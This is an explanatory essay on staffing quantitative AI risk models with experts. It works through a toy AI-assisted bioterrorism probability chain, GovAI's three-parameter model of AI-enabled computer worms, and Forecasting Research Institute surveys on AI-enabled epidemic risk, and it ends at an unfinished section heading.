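# Matching Experts to the Nodes of AI Risk Models

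## Why one expert cannot fill in a whole AI risk model

A quantitative AI risk model describes, step by step, how an AI system could lead to some harm, and assigns a number or range to each step. Engineers have long analysed nuclear power stations this way, but the practice is new in AI. Interest has grown because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk modelling, while AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on a system's capabilities without establishing how much harm would follow from crossing them.

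The steps in an AI risk model draw on different fields. One step may need a machine learning expert to judge whether an AI system can explain a laboratory technique, another a biologist to judge whether a beginner could then carry it out, and a third someone who studies terrorists to judge whether anyone dangerous would try. Even people who know AI and one other relevant field are scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes SaferAI's method, suggests that this shortage may be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI.

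### A chain of five steps

A small risk model of AI-assisted biological harm over a single year can serve as an example. Each uncertain quantity in a risk model is called a node. In this model, every node is an event that either happens or does not, so the quantity to estimate is its probability. The probabilities below are round numbers invented to show the arithmetic, not estimates of the real risk.

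| Node | Invented probability | Who knows most about it | What lies outside their field |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: an AI system has the capability to coach difficult laboratory work | 0.5 | Machine-learning researchers and AI evaluators | Whether a good test score means good coaching at the bench |
| I: a person sets out to cause an epidemic | 0.1 | Terrorism researchers and intelligence analysts | Whether access to AI tempts more people to try |
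| H: that person gets usable help from the AI system | 0.4 | No single field | Most of it, whichever expert answers |
| L: the laboratory work succeeds | 0.05 | Virologists and people who teach laboratory skills | Whether suppliers or the police stop the attempt |
| E: the release causes an epidemic | 0.2 | Epidemiologists | What this particular attacker is likely to have made |

Every value after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. The 0.05 for laboratory work is the chance of success for someone who wants to cause an epidemic and has already got usable help. With the upright bar read as "given", the whole chain is:

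P(C, I, H, L and E) = P(C) × P(I | C) × P(H | C, I) × P(L | C, I, H) × P(E | C, I, H, L)

= 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002

That is one chance in 5,000 per year. The multiplication is exact. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out for a similar chain.

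An expert can easily miss that condition. Suppose that one would-be attacker in five has laboratory training, and that with usable help the trained ones succeed a quarter of the time and the untrained ones never. A virologist who pictures the average would-be attacker will put the laboratory node at 0.05. But trained people also know better what to ask. Suppose that 80% of them get usable help, against 30% of the rest, which still averages 40%. Two in five of the people who get help are then trained, so the correct value for the laboratory node is 0.1, and the final answer doubles. The virologist can be right about the virology and still make this mistake, because the value depends on who reaches the laboratory stage, which is determined by a node from another field.

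A Bayesian network makes such links explicit. It is a risk model drawn as nodes and arrows, in which each node's distribution depends only on the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a network. Each node has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to one. A node with no arrows into it needs a single distribution, and any other node needs a distribution for each combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. In the example, an analyst could add a node for the attacker's training, with arrows to both "usable help" and "laboratory success". The experts would then have more questions to answer, since the laboratory node would need one answer for trained attackers and another for untrained ones.

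An attacker can also complete some steps in more than one way. If two independent routes to obtaining materials each have a 0.3 probability of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 0.51. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as a single obstacle understates the risk. An expert who knows only one of the routes would make this mistake, estimating 0.3 instead of 0.51.

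### What the AI system adds

The risk that the AI system adds is different from the product of the chain. To calculate it, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the value of a node or of the total risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do because of access to an AI system. Suppose the probability of laboratory success is 0.02 at baseline and 0.05 with usable help. Without AI, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.0004. With AI, one attacker in five gets usable help (0.5 × 0.4) and the other four stay at the baseline, so the yearly risk rises to 0.00052. The AI system has added 0.00012, which is less than the 0.0002 from the chain because two-fifths of the attackers who succeeded with help would have succeeded without it.

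This calculation assumes that AI changes only the laboratory step. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) raises the possibility that AI also makes bioterrorism more salient to people who might attempt it. If so, the intent node would need its own uplift estimate, which a virologist is not well qualified to give.

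Baselines are hard to set even within a field. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) blamed uncertain biological data, variation between environments, and tacit knowledge, which is the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. All three make it hard to measure uplift and track how it changes.

### Where the fields meet

No single kind of expert knows enough to fill in the node for usable help. A security researcher knows how often people get round an AI system's refusals, while a biologist knows which advice would make a difference. Predicting how a frustrated beginner behaves over months of exchanges with a chatbot may require someone who studies how adults learn.

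Refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any barrier inside or outside the AI system that lowers the chance of harm. Another is the screening of DNA orders by the companies that sell DNA. The example doesn't make clear whether the virologist's 0.05 should allow for screening, so two careful people could read the question differently. Righetti deals with this by splitting the step into two parameters, which also separates two kinds of expertise. One parameter is the chance of succeeding in the laboratory with the right equipment and no interference, and the other is the chance of getting past screening and detection in the real world.

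A panel is a group of experts who estimate the same set of nodes. For biological risk models, Anterola and colleagues want a panel to combine biosecurity specialists who can translate test scores into real-world uplift, experts on biological weapons who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers are likely to hold.

When different panels take different nodes, they need interface variables, which are quantities that one panel estimates and another takes as given. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes a general version of this arrangement, in which each panel is responsible for its own variables, defers to the other panels on theirs, and reports what it expects conditional on the values it receives. For example, "usable help" is an interface variable if AI evaluators estimate it and virologists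 use that estimate in their own judgments. The evaluators may mean that the AI system answers most technical questions correctly, while the virologists may imagine a patient tutor guiding a beginner through each step. Each panel's number can then be reasonable, but multiplying them doesn't give the probability of any definite outcome, because the panels defined "usable help" differently.

A measurable definition lets an AI evaluator and a virologist judge the same event, even if they disagree about whether it will happen. For example, Righetti defines one level of AI assistance by the result of a hypothetical randomised trial in which science graduates with access to AI are ten percentage points more likely to complete a set laboratory task within three months.

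The number of these joints depends on the model's granularity, or how finely the analyst divides it into nodes. Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off. Smaller nodes are easier to estimate and to match to a particular test of an AI system, and they better reveal which step holds an attacker back. But an expert asked a broad question can draw on a general sense of how often such things succeed, including by routes nobody has listed. That knowledge is lost when the questions are narrow, and experts answering narrow questions may have different mechanisms in mind.

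Dividing a model into more nodes also compounds any bias the experts share. If every expert puts every node too high by a factor of 1.5, the estimate for a chain of five nodes is about 7.6 times too high, and for a chain of ten about 58 times. This is a bad case, since errors in different directions would partly cancel, but it is plausible when all the experts have read the same alarming literature. The arithmetic doesn't settle how finely to divide a model, because an expert answering a single broad question about a whole chain can easily be off by more than a factor of 1.5.

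### Why the numbers come from people

It would be better to take the numbers from records. This is partly possible in cybersecurity, where analysts have breach reports, databases of software flaws and tests against real targets. Biology has much less data. *Going Viral*, an article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, draws on a database that held 107 bioterrorist incidents when it was last updated in 2017. Anterola and colleagues add that the known attacks differ greatly in perpetrator, agent and method, and that successful sophisticated attacks in modern times are too rare to give a usable rate.

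Righetti grades the evidence for each parameter of a six-parameter model and finds it uneven. The evidence is good for how many people have the relevant education and money, and for how many might die, since natural pandemics are a guide. It is poor for success in the laboratory, for how many people would want to cause an epidemic, and for whether a release would grow into one. Data are therefore best at the two ends of the model, and judgement has to fill much of the middle. Righetti notes that national security agencies may hold private data on intent, so the best-informed people may be unable to explain their estimates.

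Elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts. Oakley, in *Expert elicitation*, describes it as turning a person's beliefs about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution, often where no data exist. The analyst has to help the expert avoid overconfidence and underconfidence, then build the distribution from a few simple answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the procedure is formal because many experts are not used to expressing uncertainty as probabilities, and because the way people reason towards a probability introduces biases. For example, a virologist may know a great deal about failed experiments but never have expressed that knowledge as a percentage.

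A common format is the Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In the variant Murray and colleagues use, each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses the answers, everyone revises, and the analysts combine the revised answers. One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, because it has tens of parameters and most need an answer for each of about five levels of AI capability.

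An analyst can also test the experts with seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who score better on these questions. Neither method tests the risk model itself, because there is no record of the epidemic in the last node to check it against. A good score on virology questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging a terrorist's intentions, so each field in a model may need its own seed questions.

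### Three ways to staff a model

An analyst can ask one mixed panel to estimate every node. Murray and colleagues keep the same group throughout, arguing that estimating one part of a model helps with the others. When they simulate the total risk, they draw all the values for each run from a single expert, so that someone who is pessimistic at every step stays pessimistic in the result. This is not possible with separate panels, because no member has estimated the whole chain. But with a mixed panel, most of the estimates at any one node may come from people who specialize in other fields.

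A second option is to assign a specialist panel to each group of nodes, so that each domain expert, a person with specialist knowledge of a node's subject, answers only for that subject. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) argues for combining the work of separate panels, and holds that commissioning one comprehensive probability model is usually inappropriate except for small systems. However, the panels may understand an interface variable differently or overlook a dependence between one panel's nodes and another's, which would make the combined model unsound even if each panel's part is sound. Separate answers can be combined coherently only under certain mathematical conditions, which the case on food security and nuclear emergencies sets out.

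The remaining option is to have generalists estimate every node. These are usually superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They are practised with probabilities and can cover the whole chain. However, they may lack tacit or secret knowledge, and their record on questions that were resolved quickly may be a poor guide to their accuracy on an event that might never happen.

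Real projects blend these arrangements. Murray and colleagues, for example, bring in superforecasters to probe the domain experts' reasoning during the discussion.

Four of the nine cases below come from AI risk, including computer worms, epidemics and laboratory skill. They show whom modellers and researchers have asked, about which steps, and how specialists and generalists compare when they answer the same questions. The other five come from security, nuclear safety and food policy, where models have long been divided among experts. They show what tends to go wrong where the experts' parts meet, and which fixes have worked.

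## A computer worm model with three parameters (GovAI, 2026)

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from one machine to the next without the attacker having to break into each one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much AI could add to the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Unlike SaferAI's risk models, which have tens of parameters each, their model has three: how capable attackers are, how willing they are to attack, and how much damage an attack would do.

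Halstead and Righetti use two attacks from 2017 as reference points. They estimate that North Korea's WannaCry worm did about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to other countries, did about $10 billion. Both relied on code that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked shortly before. Halstead and Righetti call this kind of code an elite exploit. It gives an attacker remote control of a machine with high privileges, works on more than ten million systems, and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. In the dataset they use, these are the only major worm attacks since 2009, which suggests that elite exploits are the bottleneck.

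The interface variable in GovAI's computer worm model is a measurable result about AI capability. In the "Elite Exploit Uplift" scenario, a study finds that access to frontier AI enables a quarter of professional hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

### Working through the model

The model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would launch one if able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class, and the classes combine as follows:

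P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

This calculation extends the one used earlier for two routes to obtaining materials to five classes. Simply adding the five values of p would double-count years in which two classes attack. Multiplying the combined probability by damages gives the expected damage from the year's first major attack. Halstead and Righetti leave out later attacks because the first might lead to better defences or to copycats, and they saw no good way to model either.

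Capability has two parts, developing the exploit and doing the rest of the work on the worm once an exploit is available. The table gives median estimates as percentages, assuming no further AI progress, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Class of attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
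|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (about 1 million) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Lone professionals (10,000–100,000) | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.01 / 0 / 0.03 |
| Organised groups, such as criminal gangs (100–1,000) | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 | 0.1 / 0.03 / 11 |
| Mid-ranking cyber states, such as North Korea (10–50) | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 1.3 / 8 / 12 |
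| Leading cyber states, such as China (about 5) | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 2.9 / 32 / 5 |
| Any class | | | | 4 / 38 / 26 |

Halstead and Righetti's estimates give an annual chance of attack of 0.33 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.013 for mid-ranking states and 0.95 × 1 × 0.03 = 0.029 for leading states. The other three classes together add less than 0.001, so the combined chance is about 4.2% a year. If an attack did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $0.4 billion a year, and if it did $150 billion, about $6.3 billion. These figures come from multiplying medians, which is a shortcut. Halstead and Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each estimate's range.

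GovAI estimates what AI adds by repeating the calculation with the capabilities expected under Elite Exploit Uplift and subtracting the baseline. The increase is roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty.

The baseline can be roughly checked against the two attacks that occurred between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. The authors' medians imply about a third of the historical rate, and the experts' medians imply about three times the historical rate.

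### Who estimated which node

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people who were either superforecasters or knowledgeable about cybersecurity and AI's effects on it. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered questions about capability, willingness and total risk. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts answered revised questions about capability and willingness, which covered a full year instead of three months. The table's survey figures come from this second wave, so each expert median is the midpoint between the two middle answers.

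The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report. All respondents received a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' estimates. They had no chance to discuss their answers with one another.

The authors handled the damages node themselves, arguing that it depends more on economics than on cyber knowledge. This is reasonable for past attacks, because tracing losses through supply chains is work for an economist. The only study they found that explained its method estimated that NotPetya cost $9.1 billion, of which $7.3 billion was revenue lost by firms further down the victims' supply chains.

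For a future worm, however, damages also depend on how far it spreads. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered after seven hours. If its early growth had continued without the switch, and every machine had been unpatched, it would have reached 24 million infections after eight more hours and 444 million after thirteen. Halstead and Righetti consider the larger figures too high, partly because the insurer Lloyd's, which consulted specialists on how worms spread inside companies, arrived at tens of millions in its scenarios. The cost per infected machine is less uncertain, at between $2,600 and $17,000, so most of the uncertainty in damages is about cybersecurity. Separate nodes for the number of infected machines and the cost of each would have let cyber experts estimate the spread and economists the cost.

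The paper's range for damages also varies, from $10–150 billion in the chapter on damages to $1–150 billion in the simulation. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the midpoint from about $39 billion to about $12 billion, which is a large shift for a node that multiplies everything else.

### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the steps

Halstead and Righetti conclude that their estimates broadly agree with those of the experts and superforecasters on the order of magnitude of the risk. In the simulation, the three medians are usually within a factor of ten of one another, while each group's 90% range spans a factor of ten to a hundred. This agreement is loose, since even the 4% and 38% in the table differ by less than a factor of ten.

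The groups also disagree about which attackers pose the most risk. Leading states account for about two-thirds of the risk based on the authors' median estimates and nearly four-fifths based on the experts', but only about a sixth based on the superforecasters', which attribute most of the risk to organised groups and mid-ranking states. The disagreement matters for policy because respondents expected safeguards on AI systems to hinder mainly the less skilled attackers.

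The estimates differ most on willingness. The experts put the chance that at least one leading state would be willing at 35%, against 5% for the superforecasters and 3% for the authors. For organised groups, the authors' estimate is 4%, while the other two are 60% and 90%. The authors rely on the historical record, in which one leading state has released such a worm in 26 years and no organised group is known to have released one expecting widespread destruction. But the record is evidence of willingness or unwillingness only for attackers who had the means. If North Korea could not have built a major worm in the 2000s, the fact that it didn't release one then is no evidence about its intentions.

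These questions are about how governments and criminal groups make decisions, but Halstead and Righetti recruited people for their knowledge of cybersecurity or their forecasting record. A security researcher has no obvious advantage over a generalist here. The problem of how to choose experts on intent also arose in the United States bioterrorism risk assessment, discussed below.

Everyone thinks hobbyists can't develop elite exploits and leading states almost certainly can, but the experts and superforecasters disagree about the actors in between. For organised groups, the experts' median estimate is 1% and the superforecasters' is 25%. For mid-ranking states, the medians are 27% and 70%. Individual experts were even further apart on these states, with some answering between 1% and 5% and others above 50%, so the median of 27% may not reflect any expert's actual view.

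The authors were unsure of their own figures for these two classes, 6% and 33%, and moved them towards the survey results, so these figures do not independently support anyone's estimates. They were equally unsure about the willingness of organised groups and states, but there they kept their own much lower figures.

Some of the disagreement about willingness may come from how Halstead and Righetti defined the node. The chance that *at least one* member of a class is willing depends on how many members there are, and they write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. If two respondents agree that any given organised group has a one in a thousand chance of being willing, but one thinks there are 100 such groups and the other thinks there are 1,000, their answers would be about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 63%. Both numbers are within the survey's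 range for this class, so respondents who agree about motives could still give very different answers.

The missing parameter causes a different problem in the uplift scenario. For simplicity, the authors assume that all members of a class are equally capable, so 25% capability means a one in four chance that the whole class is capable. But in Elite Exploit Uplift, a quarter of lone professionals can develop an exploit and the rest can't. If ten are willing, and each has a one in four chance of being able, the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Multiplying 25% by a willingness near 100% would give only about 25%.

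### How finely to divide the model

Halstead and Righetti chose a small model partly so that readers can easily see which assumptions drive the result and try out others. Extra parameters are likely to be correlated, which amplifies errors, and each one adds a modelling choice that outsiders can hardly check. They also cite forecasting research in which simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse.

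Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others.

The worm model is larger than it looks. It has three probabilities for each of five classes, plus damages, which makes 16 numbers and 120 pairs that could be linked. Some of these links have little effect on the result. For example, the formula treats the five classes as independent. If their attacks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of any attack would equal that of the likeliest class. The authors' figure would fall from 4.2% to 2.9% and the superforecasters' from 26% to 12%, so the assumption changes the result by at most about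 a factor of two.

A link between capability and willingness within a class can matter more. North Korea is the mid-ranking state of most concern in the paper, and its use of leaked code in WannaCry is some evidence that it could not develop an elite exploit itself. The relevant number would then be North Korea's capability rather than that of a randomly chosen state in its class.

The argument for finer division is that a narrow node can go to someone who knows the subject well. Experiments support finer division only under certain conditions. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting the question improved accuracy for five of the six very large quantities. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically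 wrong by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of less than 2. Splitting made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for annual immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, because people were no surer of the components than of the total and their errors didn't cancel out.

Those were facts from almanacs, not probabilities of rare attacks. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments closer to risk modelling. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and their estimates were more accurate and more consistent when the researchers calculated them from conditional probabilities than when the students gave them directly. But *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, argues that the evidence for multiplying the probabilities of successive events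 is weak. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which warns that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the number of questions tires people out.

Whether a part is familiar depends on who estimates it. An exploit developer knows more about the time needed to build an exploit than about the yearly risk from worms, but an economist does not. So a modeller should split a node only when someone is available who knows each part better than the whole.

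By this test, the worm model is too coarse in two places. Threat researchers could have estimated the number of attackers in each class, and cyber experts could have estimated how far a worm would spread. The model rightly separates developing the exploit from the rest of the work, even though the same specialists judge both, because the evidence for each is different. Market prices of up to $7 million show how hard elite exploits are to develop, while the months after the Shadow Brokers leak show what attackers managed to do once they had one. AI companies can also test directly for exploit development.

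Dividing "the rest of the work" into a dozen stages would be harder to justify, because too few people are available to answer the questions. Only four experts completed the second wave of this survey. SaferAI had the same shortage with its more detailed models. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated AI uplift for only one of them, and language models produced the estimates for the rest.

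### Asking for the total directly

Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents in the first wave to estimate the total risk without using the model. They asked for the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and for the probability that total damage from such worms would fall within each of several ranges. Asking directly is quicker and allows for routes to harm that the model leaves out. If the direct answers differ systematically from the model's results, the experts may disagree with its structure.

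| Direct estimate | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| Same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The baseline chances of an attack are well below the 38% and 26% from multiplying each group's medians. But the comparison is imperfect because the direct question excludes attacks that do less than $10 billion of damage, and the two sets of answers come from different waves, with eight experts in one and four in the other. A fair test would put both kinds of question about the same event to the same people, or to two randomly chosen halves of one group.

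The direct answers are also inconsistent with each other. Halstead and Righetti combined each group's baseline chance of a $10 billion attack with damages of $10–100 billion. The expected damage was $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters, which roughly fits the historical record. The same groups' estimates for all data-damaging worms are six and ten times higher, respectively. Smaller attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the largest worms should do most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti reject the higher figures as implausible.

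Much of the gap may come from very small probabilities. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage each year. Few people can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, but here that difference can change the expected annual damage by billions of dollars.

Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion rules such outcomes out. The direct and modelled results therefore differ most over damages, the one node that respondents were not asked to estimate for the model. Halstead and Righetti were right to set the limit themselves if the experts were only struggling with tiny probabilities, but if the experts had good reasons to think a trillion-dollar worm possible, the model left that knowledge out. A round of discussion might have shown which was the case,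 and Halstead and Righetti suggest a Delphi format for future surveys.

The experts and superforecasters agree more closely on the proportional effect of AI than on the level of risk. Elite Exploit Uplift multiplies the chance of a $10 billion attack by 3.5 in the experts' estimates and 3 in the superforecasters', and expected damage by about 4.5 and 3.3 respectively. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the relative value of different interventions may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, and a similar argument could apply here. But all the respondents had read the same background paper, so their agreement that elite exploits are the bottleneck is not fully independent of the authors' view.

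### When the capability would arrive

All these estimates are conditional on AI having the capability. The median forecast for when it will arrive was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. The survey closed in January 2026, when AI systems were good at finding software flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was later much better at writing them, and Halstead and Righetti now describe both forecasts as conservative, meaning that the capability will probably arrive sooner.

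They don't think the threshold had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet it. The generalists' median was two years earlier than the specialists', which is evidence in the generalists' favour, although a single question is weak evidence.

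Despite the mistaken dates, the damage estimates apply whenever the capability arrives, provided that attackers and defences haven't changed much in the meantime. But AI may also open routes to damage that the model doesn't cover. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Scientific American has since described a prototype AI-powered worm, confined to an isolated virtual environment, that can learn as it spreads instead of relying on a single weakness.

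## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, and who accounts for the safeguards (2025)

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey on epidemics that closed in February 2025. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The survey had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, while the worm survey had at most eight experts.

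The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, biosecurity think tanks, and the main workshops on AI and biosecurity. It says 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. None of these routes selected people for their knowledge of machine learning, though those who came through the workshops had probably learned some. The superforecasters had earned their forecasting records on geopolitical questions.

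Respondents estimated the whole chain at once, giving the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, whether through terrorism, a state weapons programme or an accident. They then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical scenarios, in each of which AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Several other capabilities raised the median estimate by about as much.

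In effect, the test score is an interface variable, because AI evaluators can measure it and biologists can say what would follow from it. But one pair of answers suggests that the biologists found it hard to judge what would follow. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly less than for the test score. The influenza scenario should be much more alarming, because it assumes that beginners have succeeded in the lab, while a good score shows only that an AI system can answer difficult questions. The two medians are so close that their order may be an accident, but respondents with a firm idea of what a test score means in practice would have put them further apart.

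The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The gap between the groups was wider in the worm survey and in a 2022 tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did.

People can disagree even when their groups' medians are similar. Righetti reports some of the answers to the survey's narrower questions. When asked whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic today, both the experts and the superforecasters split into two camps, one close to yes and the other close to no, so being a specialist doesn't explain the disagreement.

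### A forecast that failed within months

Respondents also predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most said after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested human teams and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best of them in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

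Everyone these surveys reached seems to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, so the biologists' late forecasts are not good evidence that biologists don't follow AI. The superforecasters also expected the capabilities to take until about 2030, and the worm survey's forecasts were probably too late as well, although its experts knew about AI's effects on cybersecurity.

The biologists may also have overestimated how well virologists perform. To predict when AI will beat a human team, a forecaster needs to know how well the humans do. The forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives o3's score as 43.8% and the average for expert virologists as 22.1%. A team should do better than an individual, but a forecaster who assumed that specialists answer most such questions correctly would have put the team's score far too high and expected AI to take much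 longer to beat it.

In either case, estimates of a capability that a test can measure shouldn't depend on forecasts by biologists or generalists. The people who run the test should supply the current score and the recent trend, and the biologists should answer only the conditional question. The survey made this possible by asking respondents what they would believe if AI passed the test, so their mistake about the date didn't invalidate the 1.5% estimate.

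Still, it would be a mistake to simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. Someone who expects a result after 2030 and is told to imagine it in early 2026 will infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, which raises the risk in other ways. Some of the fivefold increase may come from that inference rather than from virology advice. And when AI passes a test years earlier than expected, the test may be easier, or less like real laboratory work, than people thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of the laboratory trial described in the next case.

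### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti, who also co-wrote the survey, drew on its answers to build the six-parameter model mentioned earlier. The model covers groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The AI scenario combines two capabilities. One is the laboratory coaching defined by a ten-point gain in a randomised trial. The other is enough help with planning that judges appointed by the US national security community would rate a graduate's attack plan as satisfactory.

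The table shows the central estimates for three groups of people, with the baseline first and the AI scenario second. The last column is the product of the others.

| Group | Number of people | Would succeed in the laboratory | Would get past real-world obstacles | Would try in a given year, per million | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 67% / 67% | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.006 / 0.012 |
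| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 26% / 26% | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.002 / 0.034 |
| Everyone else with enough money | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 26% / 26% | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.0005 / 0.010 |

The expected number of attacks totals about 0.008 a year at baseline and 0.057 with AI. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. The full simulation gives almost the same result, 0.15% at baseline (90% range 0.02–1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (0.15–13%).

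Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk with AI, when science graduates account for 60%. With AI, it therefore matters most how often ordinary graduates turn to terrorism, rather than how often trained biologists do. Righetti assumes that the biologists are ten times likelier to try than other graduates. Four of the eleven people who reviewed the model thought that technically trained people are less likely to radicalise, and two thought the opposite. If biologists were no likelier to try than other graduates, the baseline risk would fall to about 0.05% and the risk with AI only to 0.9%, so AI would multiply the risk by 17 instead of 7. A virologist can't settle how likely each group is to try, although this affects the estimate of uplift more than most questions in virology do.

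Even laboratory success depends partly on motivation. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. But respondents expected only about 35% of would-be attackers to keep going for three months, 15% for six and 5% for a year. Together these answers give an overall success rate of about 1%, and nearly two-thirds of the successes come from people who work for at least a year.

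Case studies of real plots, most of which didn't involve biology, suggest that between 5% and 45% of attackers persist for a year. Doubling the respondents' 5% estimate would raise the overall success rate by roughly half. Biological work may well discourage people sooner than bomb-making does, as Righetti suggests, but that is a judgement about terrorists made mostly by biologists. A terrorism researcher could have estimated how long people persist, and a virologist could have estimated what they would achieve in that time.

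Righetti's column for real-world obstacles is the same with and without AI because two effects roughly cancel. AI help with planning should make people better at avoiding detection. But without AI, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able and determined, so they are likely to be good at the remaining steps too. AI lets less exceptional people reach this stage, which lowers the average chance of success. The same kind of selection raised the estimate for the laboratory node in the five-step example.

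### What eleven reviewers made of it

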